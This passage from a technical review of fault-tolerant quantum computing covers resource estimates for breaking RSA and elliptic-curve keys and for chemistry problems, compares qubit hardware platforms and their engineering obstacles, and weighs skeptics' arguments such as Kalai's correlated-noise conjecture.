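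Even the grid-based estimates assume more than hardware has achieved. If the suppression factor that Google measured on Willow in 2024 held for larger codes, reaching a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would take a code distance of 81 and about 13,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, ten times Gidney's figure for qubits in use. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) recalculates the resources needed to break RSA, using the range of error rates that superconducting machines have demonstrated. Its 90% interval spans a factor of about 40, and its middle estimate is several times the conventional one. So the conventional figures are best read as what a machine would need if its builders first achieved one error per thousand operations across the whole device.

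### Elliptic curves

Elliptic-curve encryption protects web traffic, messaging apps and cryptocurrencies. Its keys are much shorter than RSA's, typically 256 bits, because the best known classical attacks on it are weaker. Shorter keys also shorten the quantum program needed to break them. Babbush and colleagues describe two such programs, one using 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates and the other using 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. They estimate that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could run either in about 20 minutes, assuming the same error rate and connections between qubits as Gidney.

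The researchers kept the circuits secret to avoid helping attackers and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without seeing the details. The proof shows that they have a circuit of the stated size and that it gave the right results on 9,000 random inputs. It covers the main step of the algorithm, and their estimate of the physical qubits needed still depends on assumptions about hardware.

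Half of the computation is the same for every Bitcoin key, so an attacker could finish that part in advance. Breaking a key would then take about 9 to 12 minutes, close to the 10 minutes Bitcoin takes on average to record a payment, so the attacker might be able to redirect a payment before the network records it. Working at that speed would require about half a million T gates a second. About 25,000 physical qubits could produce the magic states for those gates at 1 microsecond a cycle, but 2.5 million would be needed at 100 microseconds a cycle. Slower machines are therefore likely to threaten only keys that stay exposed for days. Cain and colleagues estimate that breaking a key would take 10 days with 26,000 atoms.

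Factoring and solving elliptic-curve problems are useful mainly to attackers, and will become less useful as organisations adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Gidney supports a draft plan by NIST, the US standards agency, to phase out vulnerable systems after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. He doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he doesn't want security to depend on slow progress.

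### Molecules and materials

The first calculations worth paying for are more likely to be in chemistry or materials science. The standard example is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulfur and carbon atoms in the enzyme that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Industry makes ammonia for fertiliser at high temperature and pressure, and chemists would like to know how the enzyme does it without them. FeMoco's electrons affect one another so strongly that the usual approximations are unreliable.

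*Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) uses a published estimate that one energy calculation for FeMoco takes 1,459 logical qubits and a billion Toffoli gates. Factoring takes 1,399 logical qubits and 700 million gates per run, so roughly the same machine could do either. Gidney's machine performs about 16,000 Toffoli gates a second. At that rate, the FeMoco calculation would take 17 hours, while a machine a thousand times slower would need about two years.

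To design a catalyst, chemists need to compare the energies of several stages of a reaction, so calculating one energy is not enough. The calculation also works well only if it starts from a state close to the one the chemist wants to study, and a good starting state can be hard to find. Classical methods keep improving too, which Proctor and colleagues say makes it hard to predict which problem will first justify a quantum computer.

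Simple models of materials may need a smaller quantum computer. In the Fermi–Hubbard model, which physicists use to study magnetism and superconductivity, electrons hop between the points of a grid and repel each other when they land on the same point. For a 16 × 16 grid, Webster and colleagues estimate that 58,000 physical qubits could find the lowest energy to within 0.5%, compared with 940,000 for an earlier design based on the surface code. At an error rate of 0.01%, the number falls to 20,000. A run would take 1 to 4 minutes on a machine with microsecond cycles, and would still take only 1 to 3 days on one with millisecond cycles. These estimates depend on Pinnacle's untested codes, and the results would be more useful to physicists than to manufacturers because the model is simplified.

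### How far away are today's machines?

The number of physical qubits is a poor measure of what a machine can compute, so Proctor and colleagues developed a benchmark called QUOPS. It uses random circuits that alternate single-qubit rotations with controlled-NOT gates. A circuit's size is the number of rotations plus twice the number of controlled-NOTs. The machine passes at a given size if it keeps at least about 61% of the ideal signal. Its score is the largest size it passes, excluding circuits so narrow or short that a classical computer could easily simulate them. The benchmark also measures how many of these operations the machine performs each second, after adjusting for the extra runs that noise requires.

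| Machine or task | Circuit size | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Willow | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM's ibm_boston | 204 | 310,000 |
| Helios | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios with error-corrected qubits | 40 | 4.9 |
| FeMoco, in five days | 340 million | 800 |
| RSA-2048, in five days | 250 million | 5,700 |

Many team members work at Quantinuum, which makes Helios, though Google staff ran the tests on Willow. The gap in size is a factor of about 100,000, so the choice of benchmark matters little.

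Proctor and colleagues conclude that today's machines have, or nearly have, the necessary speed. This is true of unprotected qubits, but Helios's error-corrected qubits were about 160 times too slow to complete the FeMoco calculation in five days. That figure somewhat overstates the gap, because the test used only four logical qubits and a machine with more would do more operations in each cycle. But the test used a code with a distance of only 3, and a longer calculation would need larger codes with more overhead.

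Machines without error correction can't reach the size required for useful problems, because their score is limited to about half the inverse of the physical error rate, or 500 at one error per thousand operations. Scores have doubled about every 1.4 years for Quantinuum and every 2.1 years for IBM. Even if that growth could continue, scores would not reach the required level until between 2050 and 2070. Some companies and government agencies plan to reach it in the early 2030s, which would take growth about four times as fast.

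Error correction is supposed to provide that growth. Proctor and colleagues project that a grid of 50,000 qubits with surface codes and one error per thousand operations would score about 270,000, roughly a thousandth of what FeMoco needs. A machine with 10,000 fully connected qubits and one error per ten thousand two-qubit operations would score about 2.2 million. Proctor and colleagues think an error-corrected machine would reach an earlier milestone, beating every machine without error correction, with 20 to 30 logical qubits encoded in 1,000 to 5,000 physical ones.

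## What stands between today's hundreds of qubits and a machine of that size?

The best quantum computers use roughly 100 to 450 physical qubits, while useful problems are estimated to need from about ten thousand to a million. Engineers are pursuing six main kinds of qubit. Each has to respond quickly to control signals but stay isolated from everything else. These demands conflict because any path that lets a signal reach a qubit also lets in noise.

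| Platform | Qubits in the best machines | Best published two-qubit error | Time for one round of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting circuits | 105 to 156 | Under 0.1% | About 1 microsecond |
| Neutral atoms | 448 | About 0.3% | Several milliseconds |
| Trapped ions | 98 | About 0.01%, on a small device | A few milliseconds |
| Photons | About a dozen | About 0.8%, ignoring lost photons | Not yet shown |
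| Silicon spins | About a dozen | Between 0.1% and 1% | Not yet shown |
| Topological qubits | None confirmed | None | None |

The error rates in the table come from the best devices, but error correction depends on typical ones and on every step of the cycle. Tom's Hardware's *IBM unveils new 'Quantum Nighthawk' 120-qubit processor and software stack* reports errors below 0.1% for just over half of the qubit pairs IBM tested on its Heron chips. On Google's Willow, two-qubit gates fail 0.28% of the time on average, measurements fail 0.8% of the time, and qubits waiting during a cycle pick up errors 0.9% of the time.

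### Superconducting circuits

A superconducting qubit is a tiny metal circuit in which current oscillates about five billion times a second. Its two lowest energy levels represent 0 and 1. A Josephson junction makes the levels unevenly spaced, so a microwave pulse tuned to the step from 0 to 1 does not also push the circuit to a third level. On Willow, a single-qubit pulse lasts 25 nanoseconds, a two-qubit gate 42 and a measurement 375.

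The circuit has to be extremely cold, because heat can also lift it from 0 to 1. At 20 millikelvin (thousandths of a degree above absolute zero), the chance of finding it in state 1 is about six in a million, according to the e^(−E/kT) rule. At 1 kelvin, the qubit would be in state 1 almost half the time. A dilution refrigerator reaches millikelvin temperatures using a mixture of two forms of helium. It cools through a series of plates and can remove far less heat at each colder plate.

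Every control line carries heat down through those plates. *Engineering cryogenic setups for 100-qubit scale superconducting circuit systems* (2018) describes a design with 124 microwave lines for 50 qubits. Newer chips also have adjustable couplers, which switch the interaction between neighbouring qubits on and off. In *Cryogenic Thermal Modeling of Microwave High Density Signaling* (2025), a model chip with 100 qubits has 180 couplers and needs about 430 lines in all if each coupler takes one line.

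### Heat at 100,000 qubits

Shresthamali, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Thermal Scalability for Large-Scale Superconducting Quantum Systems*, modelled where this heat comes from. They used a simple design that has one control line per qubit and reads out four qubits through each amplifier. For the refrigerator, they took the KIDE, one of the largest on sale, and estimated its cooling power because the manufacturer has not published it. With their figures, the two largest loads at 100,000 qubits are:

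| Source of heat | Number | Heat from each | Total | One refrigerator can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines reaching the coldest plate | 150,000 | 12 nanowatts | 1.8 milliwatts | 0.09 milliwatts |
| Amplifiers at 4 kelvin, with their copper power wires | 25,000 | 28 milliwatts | 700 watts | 6 watts |

Heat from the lines alone would take up the cooling capacity of 20 refrigerators, and heat from the amplifiers that of 117. With smaller heat sources included, the full model gives 776 qubits per refrigerator, or about 130 refrigerators for a 100,000-qubit machine. Nearly three quarters of the amplifier heat flows down the copper wires, so better wires help as much as better amplifiers. With low-power amplifiers and wires of manganin, an alloy that conducts heat poorly, one refrigerator can hold 4,688 qubits, and the machine would need about 21.

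The coldest plate then becomes the limit. Shresthamali and colleagues found ways to reach 12,000 or more qubits per refrigerator, but their best design needs more cooling power at 50 kelvin and superconducting cables that exist only as laboratory prototypes. The low-power amplifiers also boost the signal less, which could make measurements less accurate. If measurement errors rose fourfold, each logical qubit would need a code distance of 23 instead of 13 to reach the same error rate, and the 4,688 qubits would hold 4 logical qubits instead of 13.

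A separate study supports the conclusion that cooling at the coldest plate isn't the first limit. *Design and Operation of Wafer-Scale Packages Containing >500 Superconducting Qubits* (2026) predicts that a fully wired package of just over 500 qubits would produce about 3 microwatts of heat at that plate, while a commercial refrigerator can remove 25 to 30 microwatts there. So far the team has wired and measured only some of the qubits.

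Helium-3, the rarer form of helium, may also become scarce. Most of it comes from the decay of tritium made for nuclear weapons. *Enabling Technologies for Scalable Superconducting Quantum Computing* (Croot, Nowrouzi and colleagues, 2025) cites an IBM system that uses a litre of helium-3 for about every 25 qubits. At that rate, 100,000 qubits would need 4,000 litres, while the world supply was for many years around 10,000 litres a year. Lowering the heat per qubit would also reduce the helium needed.

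### Moving the electronics into the cold

Most machines generate their control signals in racks of equipment at room temperature. Croot and colleagues, who include researchers at IBM and at the refrigerator maker Bluefors, put the early cost of this equipment at about $50,000 per qubit, or $5 billion for 100,000 qubits. Custom electronics may have cut that about tenfold, to $500 million, which is still a lot for one part of the machine.

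Putting the control chips inside the refrigerator at 4 kelvin would remove many of the cables, but the chips produce heat. Kawabata (2026), in *Integration and Resource Estimation of Cryoelectronics for Superconducting Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers*, assumes an optimistic 5 milliwatts per qubit. For 10,000 qubits, that is 50 watts, while a standard refrigerator can remove about 2 watts at that temperature. With that limit, the machine could run only 4% of its qubits at once, but error correction works on all of them in every cycle. A chip that IBM researchers used to run a two-qubit gate produced 23 milliwatts per qubit. Fermilab, the US physics laboratory, is building a refrigerator called Colossus that should remove 200 watts at 4 kelvin, enough for 10,000 qubits at 5 milliwatts each but not at 23.

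Superconducting logic, the pulse-based switches described earlier, would produce much less heat. Kawabata cites about 1.6 microwatts per qubit for one kind, or 16 milliwatts for 10,000 qubits. But these circuits are hard to make in large numbers and can disturb nearby qubits, so Kawabata expects engineers to divide the work among room-temperature electronics, cold silicon chips and superconducting circuits.

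### Chip yield and radiation

IBM's current Nighthawk chip has 458 physical qubits, but users can program only 120 of them, according to Hardwareluxx's *IBM Quantum Nighthawk r3*. The larger number probably includes the chip's 218 couplers, which are circuits similar to qubits. The planned r3 version will have 2,034 physical qubits, 520 of them programmable. Physical qubit counts from different companies are comparable only if they include the same kinds of components.

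Larger chips are also more likely to contain a fault. If one circuit in 10,000 fails, a chip with 2,034 circuits has about an 82% chance of being perfect, while a chip with 50,000 has less than a 1% chance. Error-correcting codes can work around a few dead qubits, but this makes them somewhat less reliable. Even working qubits can cause errors if two neighbours oscillate at nearly the same frequency, because a pulse meant for one disturbs the other. IBM now makes its chips on standard 300-millimetre wafers and says this has at least halved development time.

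Cosmic rays and natural radioactivity also cause bursts of errors. A particle that hits the chip breaks up many of the paired electrons that carry current in a superconductor, and the loose electrons take energy from nearby qubits. Google largely stopped these bursts by redesigning its junctions so that their two layers have different energy gaps, which makes it hard for loose electrons to cross. The rarer, unexplained bursts remain. If their rate, about one an hour on the 72-qubit chip, grows with chip area, a machine with 900,000 qubits would have three or four every second. A patch at distance 25 is much wider than the area one burst hits, so the code may be able to correct the damage, but no experiment has tested a surface code of that size.

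### Joining chips and refrigerators

Because of these limits, companies plan to build large machines from many smaller chips. Geekweek's *Połączyli procesory kwantowe zwykłym kablem* describes how IBM joined two Nighthawk chips with four 80-centimetre aluminium cables. A cable resonates at certain frequencies. Engineers tune a qubit at each end to one of those frequencies, and the quantum state then passes through the cable from one qubit to the other. IT-Online's *IBM's Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality* (2026) reports that the transfer was 99.3% accurate, compared with IBM's target of 99.9%.

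The current accuracy of links between chips may already be good enough for the surface code. In *Taming Spacetime Overhead and Design Complexity in Distributed Fault-Tolerant Superconducting Quantum Computation*, Yu and Liu (2026) calculate what happens if these links fail 1% of the time and take up to 25 times as long as gates within a chip. Factoring a 2,048-bit number would then take about 2 million qubits and 4.4 days, compared with 1.3 million qubits and 3.4 days on one ideal chip. The increase is modest because only the checks along the edge of each chip use the links, and the code tolerates nearly ten times as many errors there as in the middle. Each chip could hold from a few thousand to nearly 200,000 qubits with little effect on the total.

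IBM's measured transfer error of 0.7% is already within that assumption. However, a transfer is only one part of a full check, and a machine of this size would need a very large number of links instead of four. Yu and Liu also assume an error rate of 0.1% within each chip, which typical gates have not yet reached.

The chips in a large machine will not all fit in one refrigerator. In August 2026, IBM (2026) joined two refrigerator modules into one cold space, which has up to 12 times as much room for wiring as its usual machines. The pair took nearly five days to reach 4 kelvin and cooled below 15 millikelvin soon after. Repairing a cold part means warming the machine and cooling it again, so each failure would stop a large machine for days unless engineers could isolate one module while the others kept running. Croot and colleagues list that ability as a future need.

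### Neutral atoms

A neutral-atom computer holds each atom in a tightly focused laser beam inside a vacuum chamber. Two long-lived energy levels represent 0 and 1. To perform a two-qubit gate, the machine moves two atoms within a few micrometres of each other and applies another laser that can excite either one to a Rydberg state, in which the outer electron orbits far from the nucleus. The strong field of an atom in that state prevents its neighbour from entering the same state, so what happens to one atom depends on the other. All atoms of an isotope are identical, and they need no wires.

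Holding atoms is much easier than computing with them. A group at the California Institute of Technology has held 6,100 atoms in a state suitable for computing, and other researchers have produced 360,000 laser traps but have not yet loaded them with atoms. The largest computations have used fewer than 500 atoms, because accurate gates need intense laser light, which so far covers only a few hundred atoms at once.

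Cain and colleagues, most of whom work at Oratomic, a start-up developing neutral-atom computers, point out that existing machines waste most of that light. A gate takes about 200 nanoseconds and the next one starts at least 200 microseconds later, so the laser is in use at most about 0.1% of the time. Sweeping the beam from one group of atoms to the next during the gaps could let the same laser serve up to a thousand times as many atoms. This would work only if the beam moved accurately enough to keep gate errors low, which no one has shown at that scale.

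Atoms also escape from their traps when stray gas molecules knock them out or when measurement and gates heat them. If one atom in 10,000 were lost per cycle, a machine with 102,000 atoms and a 1-millisecond cycle would need about 10,000 replacements a second for the 97 days that Cain and colleagues estimate for factoring. That rate is within reach, since in 2025 a Harvard-led team supplied more than 30,000 fresh qubits a second and kept an array of over 3,000 atoms full for more than two hours. If one atom in 1,000 were lost, the machine would need about 100,000 replacements a second, roughly three times what the team achieved.

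Slow operation is harder to fix. An atom that moves too fast heats up and can leave its trap, and a camera needs time to collect enough light to tell 0 from 1. Moving and measuring atoms takes between 100 microseconds and several milliseconds, and the best recent error-correction experiment needed several milliseconds per cycle. Cain and colleagues assume 1 millisecond per cycle and acknowledge that reaching that speed may take new technology.

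### Trapped ions

An ion is an electrically charged atom, so electrodes on a chip can hold and move it. Ions repel each other, so two in the same trap vibrate together. Lasers push each ion by an amount that depends on whether it is in state 0 or 1, and the shared vibration turns those pushes into a two-qubit gate. In October 2025, the American company IonQ announced a two-qubit gate error of about 0.01%, the lowest on any platform.

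Quantinuum's Helios carries its ions to special zones for each gate, and moving them takes much of its time. In the benchmark described earlier, Willow performed about 66,000 times as many operations a second as Helios. Proctor and colleagues found that Helios handles slightly smaller circuits when they involve more ions, because moving the ions shifts the phases of their states. A larger trap with the same number of gate zones would take longer per cycle, since more pairs would have to share those zones. Adding zones would solve that, but each new zone needs its own electrodes and laser light.

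One trap chip can't hold a million ions, so engineers also need to connect chips. In 2023, a British team moved ions between adjacent trap chips about 2,400 times a second, losing fewer than one ion in ten million transfers. In 2025, researchers at Oxford used light to connect two traps about two metres apart, but the two-qubit gate between them was only about 86% accurate and much slower than a gate within a trap. Moving ions between chips works well enough to build on, but the chips have to line up almost perfectly.

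### Photons

In a photonic machine, a photon represents 0 in one light channel and 1 in another. Photons hardly interact, so engineers use interference and measurement instead of a direct gate. In fusion, two photons meet at a beam splitter and detectors record where they come out, which can entangle the photons that remain. Simple fusions succeed half the time, so the machine makes many attempts and uses fast optical switches to select the successful ones.

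The main obstacle for photonic machines is that every component absorbs or scatters some of the light. If each component loses 1%, a photon has about a 60% chance of surviving 50 of them. Error correction can handle some loss, because a detector that registers nothing shows which photon is missing, but published designs tolerate only a few percent in total. To stay below 3% across 30 components, each can lose no more than about 0.1%. Switches and photon sources still lose more than that. But photons travel through ordinary optical fibre, which makes connecting modules easy, and most of the machine can work at much higher temperatures than superconducting qubits can.

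### Silicon spins

A silicon spin qubit is a single electron held under electrodes much like a transistor's. The electron's spin makes it act like a tiny magnet that points either along a magnetic field or against it. The regions that hold the electrons, called quantum dots, can sit about 100 nanometres apart, so a million would fit in a square a tenth of a millimetre wide. Chip factories already make similar structures.

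*Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* (2026) assumes that one refrigerator could hold so many qubits that its power, 5 to 10 kilowatts, would not depend on their number. The wires are harder to fit. Each dot needs its own voltages, because defects and surface roughness a few atoms high make every dot slightly different, and the interaction between two electrons changes exponentially with the barrier between them. If the dots were identical, thousands could share one control line. Intel has built a chip that sits near the qubits and distributes a few incoming signals to up to 64 terminals, which saves wires, but each dot still needs its own voltages.

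### The dispute over topological qubits

Microsoft hopes to avoid most of the overhead of error correction with a qubit that resists errors by its nature. The design uses a very thin semiconductor wire coated with a superconductor. Theory predicts that, in the right conditions, a Majorana zero mode forms at each end of the wire, and the two modes together make up one electron state. The qubit stores its value in whether the number of electrons is even or odd. A disturbance at one end can't reveal this value or easily change it, and the protection should improve exponentially as the wire gets longer.

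In February 2025, Microsoft announced Majorana 1, a chip it said contained eight topological qubits, and reported in *Nature* that it could measure whether a wire held an even or odd number of electrons. Microsoft wrote in the paper that the measurements did not by themselves determine whether the states were topological. *Nature*'s editors wrote in the published review file that the results were not evidence of Majorana modes in the devices. Imperfections can trap ordinary electron states near the ends of the wire, and these can give the same signal.

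Microsoft's case therefore depends heavily on a separate test for whether a wire is in the topological state. Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, argued in 2025 that the result of this test changes with the range of data researchers include, and that ordinary wires can pass it. Microsoft rejects the criticism. Some physicists are also cautious because in 2021 a Delft group with close ties to Microsoft retracted a prominent 2018 paper on Majorana modes.

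Direct evidence of a topological qubit would be errors that fall exponentially as the wire gets longer, or the effect that theory predicts when the modes are exchanged. In July 2025, Microsoft published measurements of the two properties a qubit needs. One property lasted about 12 milliseconds. The other lasted about 15 microseconds, which is shorter than the lifetime of good superconducting qubits. These results are compatible with a topological qubit but do not establish one, and Microsoft had not demonstrated a two-qubit gate.

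### Obstacles that all platforms share

Like radiation, shared equipment can cause errors in many qubits at once. One unstable laser, for example, can disturb hundreds of atoms. Leakage is another common problem, which Willow and Helios have controlled only in small codes.

Calibration becomes harder as a machine grows. If each qubit and coupler has five settings, a chip with 1,000 qubits and 2,000 couplers has 15,000 settings that can drift. *First Practical Experiences Integrating Quantum Computers with HPC Resources* (2025) explains that small changes in room temperature alter the timing of signals in the cables of a 20-qubit machine, which affects its measurements. A computation that lasts days can't stop for recalibration, so the machine has to adjust its settings while it runs, as Willow did in Google's reinforcement-learning experiment.

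Decoders have about a thousandth as much time per cycle on a superconducting machine as on one that uses atoms or ions. Superconducting machines therefore need much more classical hardware, some of which may have to sit close to the qubits.

Estimates of electrical power vary widely. The 20-qubit machine draws up to 30 kilowatts while cooling down, but most of that goes to the refrigerator and would barely rise with a few more qubits. *The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (2026) cites a working paper from RAND, a research organisation, that assumes 6.25 watts per qubit. At that rate, the 20-million-qubit factoring machine would draw 125 megawatts and use about 890 megawatt-hours. Gidney's smaller machine would draw only 5.6 megawatts but use about 670 megawatt-hours over five days, so it would reduce peak power much more than total energy.

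Croot and colleagues' figures imply a higher power demand. They assume about 1,000 qubits per refrigerator, cooled by two or three units that each draw 10 to 15 kilowatts. That comes to 20 to 45 watts per qubit, or 18 to 40 megawatts for 900,000 qubits. A big installation could be much more efficient, because large helium plants like those in physics laboratories need about 220 watts to remove one watt at 4.5 kelvin, compared with 1,500 for the refrigerator units. Electricity would still be a small part of the cost of one computation. At $100 per megawatt-hour, 890 megawatt-hours would cost $89,000, while the control electronics alone would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

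### Which obstacles have a working solution?

For the three most advanced platforms, engineers have demonstrated solutions to many of the main obstacles, usually one at a time and on small devices.

| Obstacle | Demonstrated at small scale | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Linking superconducting chips | Four cables between two chips | Error correction across many links |
| Heat from amplifiers | Low-power amplifiers | A refrigerator with thousands of fully wired qubits |
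| Lost atoms | An array of 3,000 refilled for two hours | Refilling during a long error-corrected program |
| Joining ion traps | Ions moved between two chips | Gates and error correction across many chips |
| Leakage | Resets on Willow and Helios | Resets in codes with thousands of qubits |

Other obstacles have no demonstrated solution even at small scale. Components for photonic machines lose too much light, silicon dots are not uniform enough to share control lines, and Microsoft has yet to confirm a topological qubit. No one has run accurate gates on thousands of atoms at once, or cut the cycle time of an atom or ion machine to near a microsecond. Cold control chips produce too much heat for the refrigerators now in use.

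Solutions that work separately may also interfere with each other. Low-power amplifiers leave room for more qubits but may make measurements worse, and moving atoms faster shortens the cycle but loses more of them. Cain and colleagues write that the methods their atom machine needs "appear to be mutually compatible", but they expect that combining them will take substantial work. The machines that have come closest to doing so have fewer than 500 qubits.

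## Could a law of nature forbid large quantum computers?

Better engineering could in principle remove every obstacle described so far. A few mathematicians and physicists expect quantum computers to fail anyway. Some accept quantum mechanics but think real noise violates the assumptions of the threshold theorem. Others think quantum mechanics itself becomes inaccurate once enough qubits are entangled.

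### Errors that strike together

The threshold theorem still holds when a single fault hits several qubits, provided such faults become rapidly rarer as the number of qubits they hit increases. In *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*, the mathematician Gil Kalai (2026) doubts that faults in nature meet this condition.

A faulty two-qubit gate sometimes scrambles both its qubits, leaving them in a completely random state, with some probability t. Suppose a machine has three qubits in a row. One gate entangles the first with the second, another entangles the second with the third, and the machine then measures the middle one. The outer two end up entangled although they never shared a gate. If the gates fail independently, noise scrambles both outer qubits only when both gates fail, which has probability t². For t = 0.5%, that is one run in 40,000, compared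 with one in 200 for a direct gate. Kalai conjectures that noise will instead scramble both qubits at a rate close to t, however a machine entangles two physical qubits.

This would ruin error correction, because a code entangles most of its qubits with one another. Suppose that in each round of checks every qubit suffers an error with probability 2t/3 and every pair suffers one together with probability t/3. Kalai proves that in a large code, the probability that at least a quarter of the qubits fail in the same round is then at least about 0.22t. With t at 0.5%, that would happen in at least about one round in 900. Independent errors would practically never do this. A distance-25 surface code is guaranteed to correct only 12 errors, while a quarter of its data qubits is 156. A bigger code would not help, because the number of qubits that fail together grows with the size of the code.

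The conjecture's weakness is that it doesn't identify what would cause the correlated errors. A machine with 1,000 qubits has 499,500 pairs but can run at most 500 two-qubit gates at once, so most pairs go many rounds without interacting. In the standard theory, repeated correction removes any errors they once shared. Kalai answers that he is describing the form of the noise, not its source. In his 2006 paper *How Quantum Computers Can Fail*, he denied that entanglement causes the correlation but suggested that the process of creating entanglement might. He and Greg Kuperberg later proved that even noise that spreads from qubit to qubit would not defeat error correction. Kalai says the noise would also have to be correlated with the future to defeat it.

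A few qubits are enough to test the conjecture. An experimenter would build the indirect gate, run it on 16 known combinations of inputs and reconstruct its errors from the outputs, then do the same for a direct gate. Measuring the entangled pair alone would not be enough, because a maximally entangled pair looks the same whether one member or both have been scrambled. Kalai concedes that few experimenters will think the test worth their time.

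Sampling experiments don't settle whether a law of nature forbids large quantum computers. Their accuracy falls roughly as it would if every gate failed independently, and Aaronson (2024), in *The Google Willow thing*, counts about half a dozen experiments that show this. But Kalai correctly replies that these accuracy scores estimate how often nothing went wrong, not how many qubits fail when something does.

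Data from Quantinuum's Helios are stronger evidence against Kalai's view. If t is 0.05%, about half the error Helios makes per operation on two unprotected ions, his formula requires at least ten of the 37 data ions in its distance-7 code to fail together in about one cycle in 8,400. The machine ran 580,000 cycles, which should have included about 70 such bursts. The code is guaranteed to correct only three errors, yet only three runs failed. The estimate is rough, since Kalai's formula comes from a deliberately simple model and a decoder will sometimes repair a large burst by luck. But if every pair in the code behaves as the model assumes, t must be several times smaller than the gate errors, which is hard to reconcile with "comparable". Kalai published his paper days before these data appeared.

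### Too noisy to compute

Kalai thinks his second argument, which uses only ordinary noise, is the stronger of the two. It began with a 2014 paper he wrote with Guy Kindler on machines that sample the paths of photons. The probabilities of a quantum computer's outputs can be written as a sum of terms, each of which depends on whether a group of output bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. If noise flips each bit with probability ε, it multiplies a term involving k bits by (1 − 2ε)ᵏ. When ε is 5%, a two-bit term keeps 81% of its size and a 50-bit term keeps 0.5%. The terms that make sampling hard for classical computers involve many bits, so noise removes them first. What remains belongs to a class that Kalai and Kindler call low-degree polynomials, which can compute far less than an ordinary computer.

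Kalai concludes that no quantum computer without error correction can beat classical computers. He adds that engineers won't achieve good error correction either, because it requires even less noise than a sampling experiment. He expects gate errors to stop falling before they get that low.

In 2022 Dorit Aharonov and colleagues strengthened the first step with a classical algorithm that imitates noisy random circuits in polynomial time. But their result, like Kalai's, applies to circuits that keep growing while the error rate stays fixed. Experimenters choose a circuit small enough for some signal to survive. With 1,000 gates and an error rate of 0.3% per gate, about 5% of runs have no error at all, and the proof doesn't show that those runs are easy to imitate.

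Kalai's step from sampling to error correction has held up less well. In *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019), he wrote that the main trouble was that noise rates could not be reduced toward the threshold. Willow and Helios have since operated below it. In an interview that Quantum Computing Report published in April 2026, he said that error-correction results were not yet strong enough to refute him but that he had to study them carefully, and that neither argument was ironclad.

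Kalai accepts that Google's 2019 sampling experiment "directly refutes my conjecture" if it stands, so he has spent years examining its data with the statisticians Yosi Rinott and Tomer Shoham and, more recently, Carsten Voelkmann. Google predicted the chip's overall accuracy by multiplying the estimated accuracies of its parts, and Kalai finds the match between prediction and measurement too close to be believable. He also suspects that the calibration used classical calculations of what the circuits should produce, and he complains that some raw data are missing. He still sees no conclusive evidence that anyone has, without such calculations, produced half a million samples from a 20-qubit circuit of depth 14 with a score above 0.2, a much easier goal than Google's.

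Aaronson answered in 2024 that later experiments had made the 2019 one irrelevant. Kalai objected that IBM's largest random-circuit experiment had only six or seven qubits, which made Google's claims look suspicious. That objection is now out of date, because IBM has since sampled circuits of 61 and 70 qubits. A separate team calculated the exact probability of every published sample from the 70-qubit circuit and got a score of 0.35. Because outsiders calculated that score, it is much harder to blame on calibration. Kalai could still reply that IBM kept only the runs that passed its error checks, and his argument doesn't cover machines that detect errors.

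### Too many amplitudes to control

In *When will we have a quantum computer?* (2019), the physicist Mikhail Dyakonov objects at an earlier stage. A machine with 1,000 qubits has about 10³⁰⁰ amplitudes, each of which can vary continuously. Unlike a bit, a continuous quantity can't be set exactly. He asks how precisely an engineer must produce a number such as √2, which appears in many gates, and whether 1.41 is good enough.

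A slightly inaccurate gate shifts the quantum state slightly. Later gates cannot enlarge that shift, however many amplitudes they act on, so errors at most add up. If an engineer uses 1.4142 for √2, each gate is off by about one part in 100,000, and a program of 1,000 gates ends up off by at most about 1%.

Longer programs need error correction. Measuring the checks either removes a small error or turns it into a full flip that the decoder can correct, which stops small errors from building up. Suppose a faulty control turns a qubit too far in the same direction at every step, leaving an amplitude of 0.01 for the wrong state after one step. Without checks, the turns add up, and after 100 steps a measurement would find the qubit in the wrong state 71% of the time. If the machine measures the checks after each step, the chance of even one flip in 100 steps is about 1%. In a distance-25 surface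 code, engineers apply gates to one or two qubits at a time and read 624 checks, each of which gives 0 or 1, so they never have to control 10³⁰⁰ amplitudes individually.

Dyakonov is right that the theorem holds only under certain assumptions. The checks would not protect a machine whose noise regularly hit many qubits at once. That is Kalai's argument, however, and the number of amplitudes does not strengthen it.

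He also has a point about missed goals. In 2002, a panel advising the US government set a goal of running a simple algorithm on several logical qubits, using about 50 physical qubits, by 2012, and the field missed it badly. But his own forecast was also wrong. In 2019 he wrote that going from 5 qubits to 50 presented "hardly surmountable" difficulties.

### The energy of a control pulse

Julio Gea-Banacloche, a physicist at the University of Arkansas, argued in 2002 that a quantum gate needs a minimum amount of energy to reach a given accuracy. The laser or microwave pulse that controls a qubit is a quantum object, so its strength and phase fluctuate. A pulse with an average of n photons causes an error with a probability of roughly 1/n, so making gates ten times as accurate takes at least ten times the energy.

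For superconducting qubits, the minimum pulse energy is small. A microwave photon at 5 gigahertz carries 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ joules, so an error rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 3.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per pulse, about 11 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. Ten pulses per qubit every microsecond use a third of a picowatt, while each control line already brings about 12 nanowatts of heat to the coldest plate, about 36,000 times as much. The minimum would matter if a machine had to run trillions of gates without error correction, because each pulse would then need trillions of photons. With error correction, the physical error rate can stay the same as programs get longer.

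### If quantum mechanics fails

Gerard 't Hooft, who won a Nobel prize for his work on particle physics, believes that quantum mechanics describes a deeper classical system, something like a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule. In *The Cellular Automaton Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2016), he predicted that no quantum computer will outperform an imaginary classical computer with a memory cell in each of the smallest possible units of space, and each cell updating as fast as physically possible.

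't Hooft's limit would not protect today's encryption. The stricter of his two versions, which counts one cell per unit of surface, would allow a computer a metre across to perform about 10¹¹³ steps a second. The best known classical method needs very roughly 10³⁵ steps to factor a 2,048-bit number. His own example of an impossible task was factoring a number with millions of digits.

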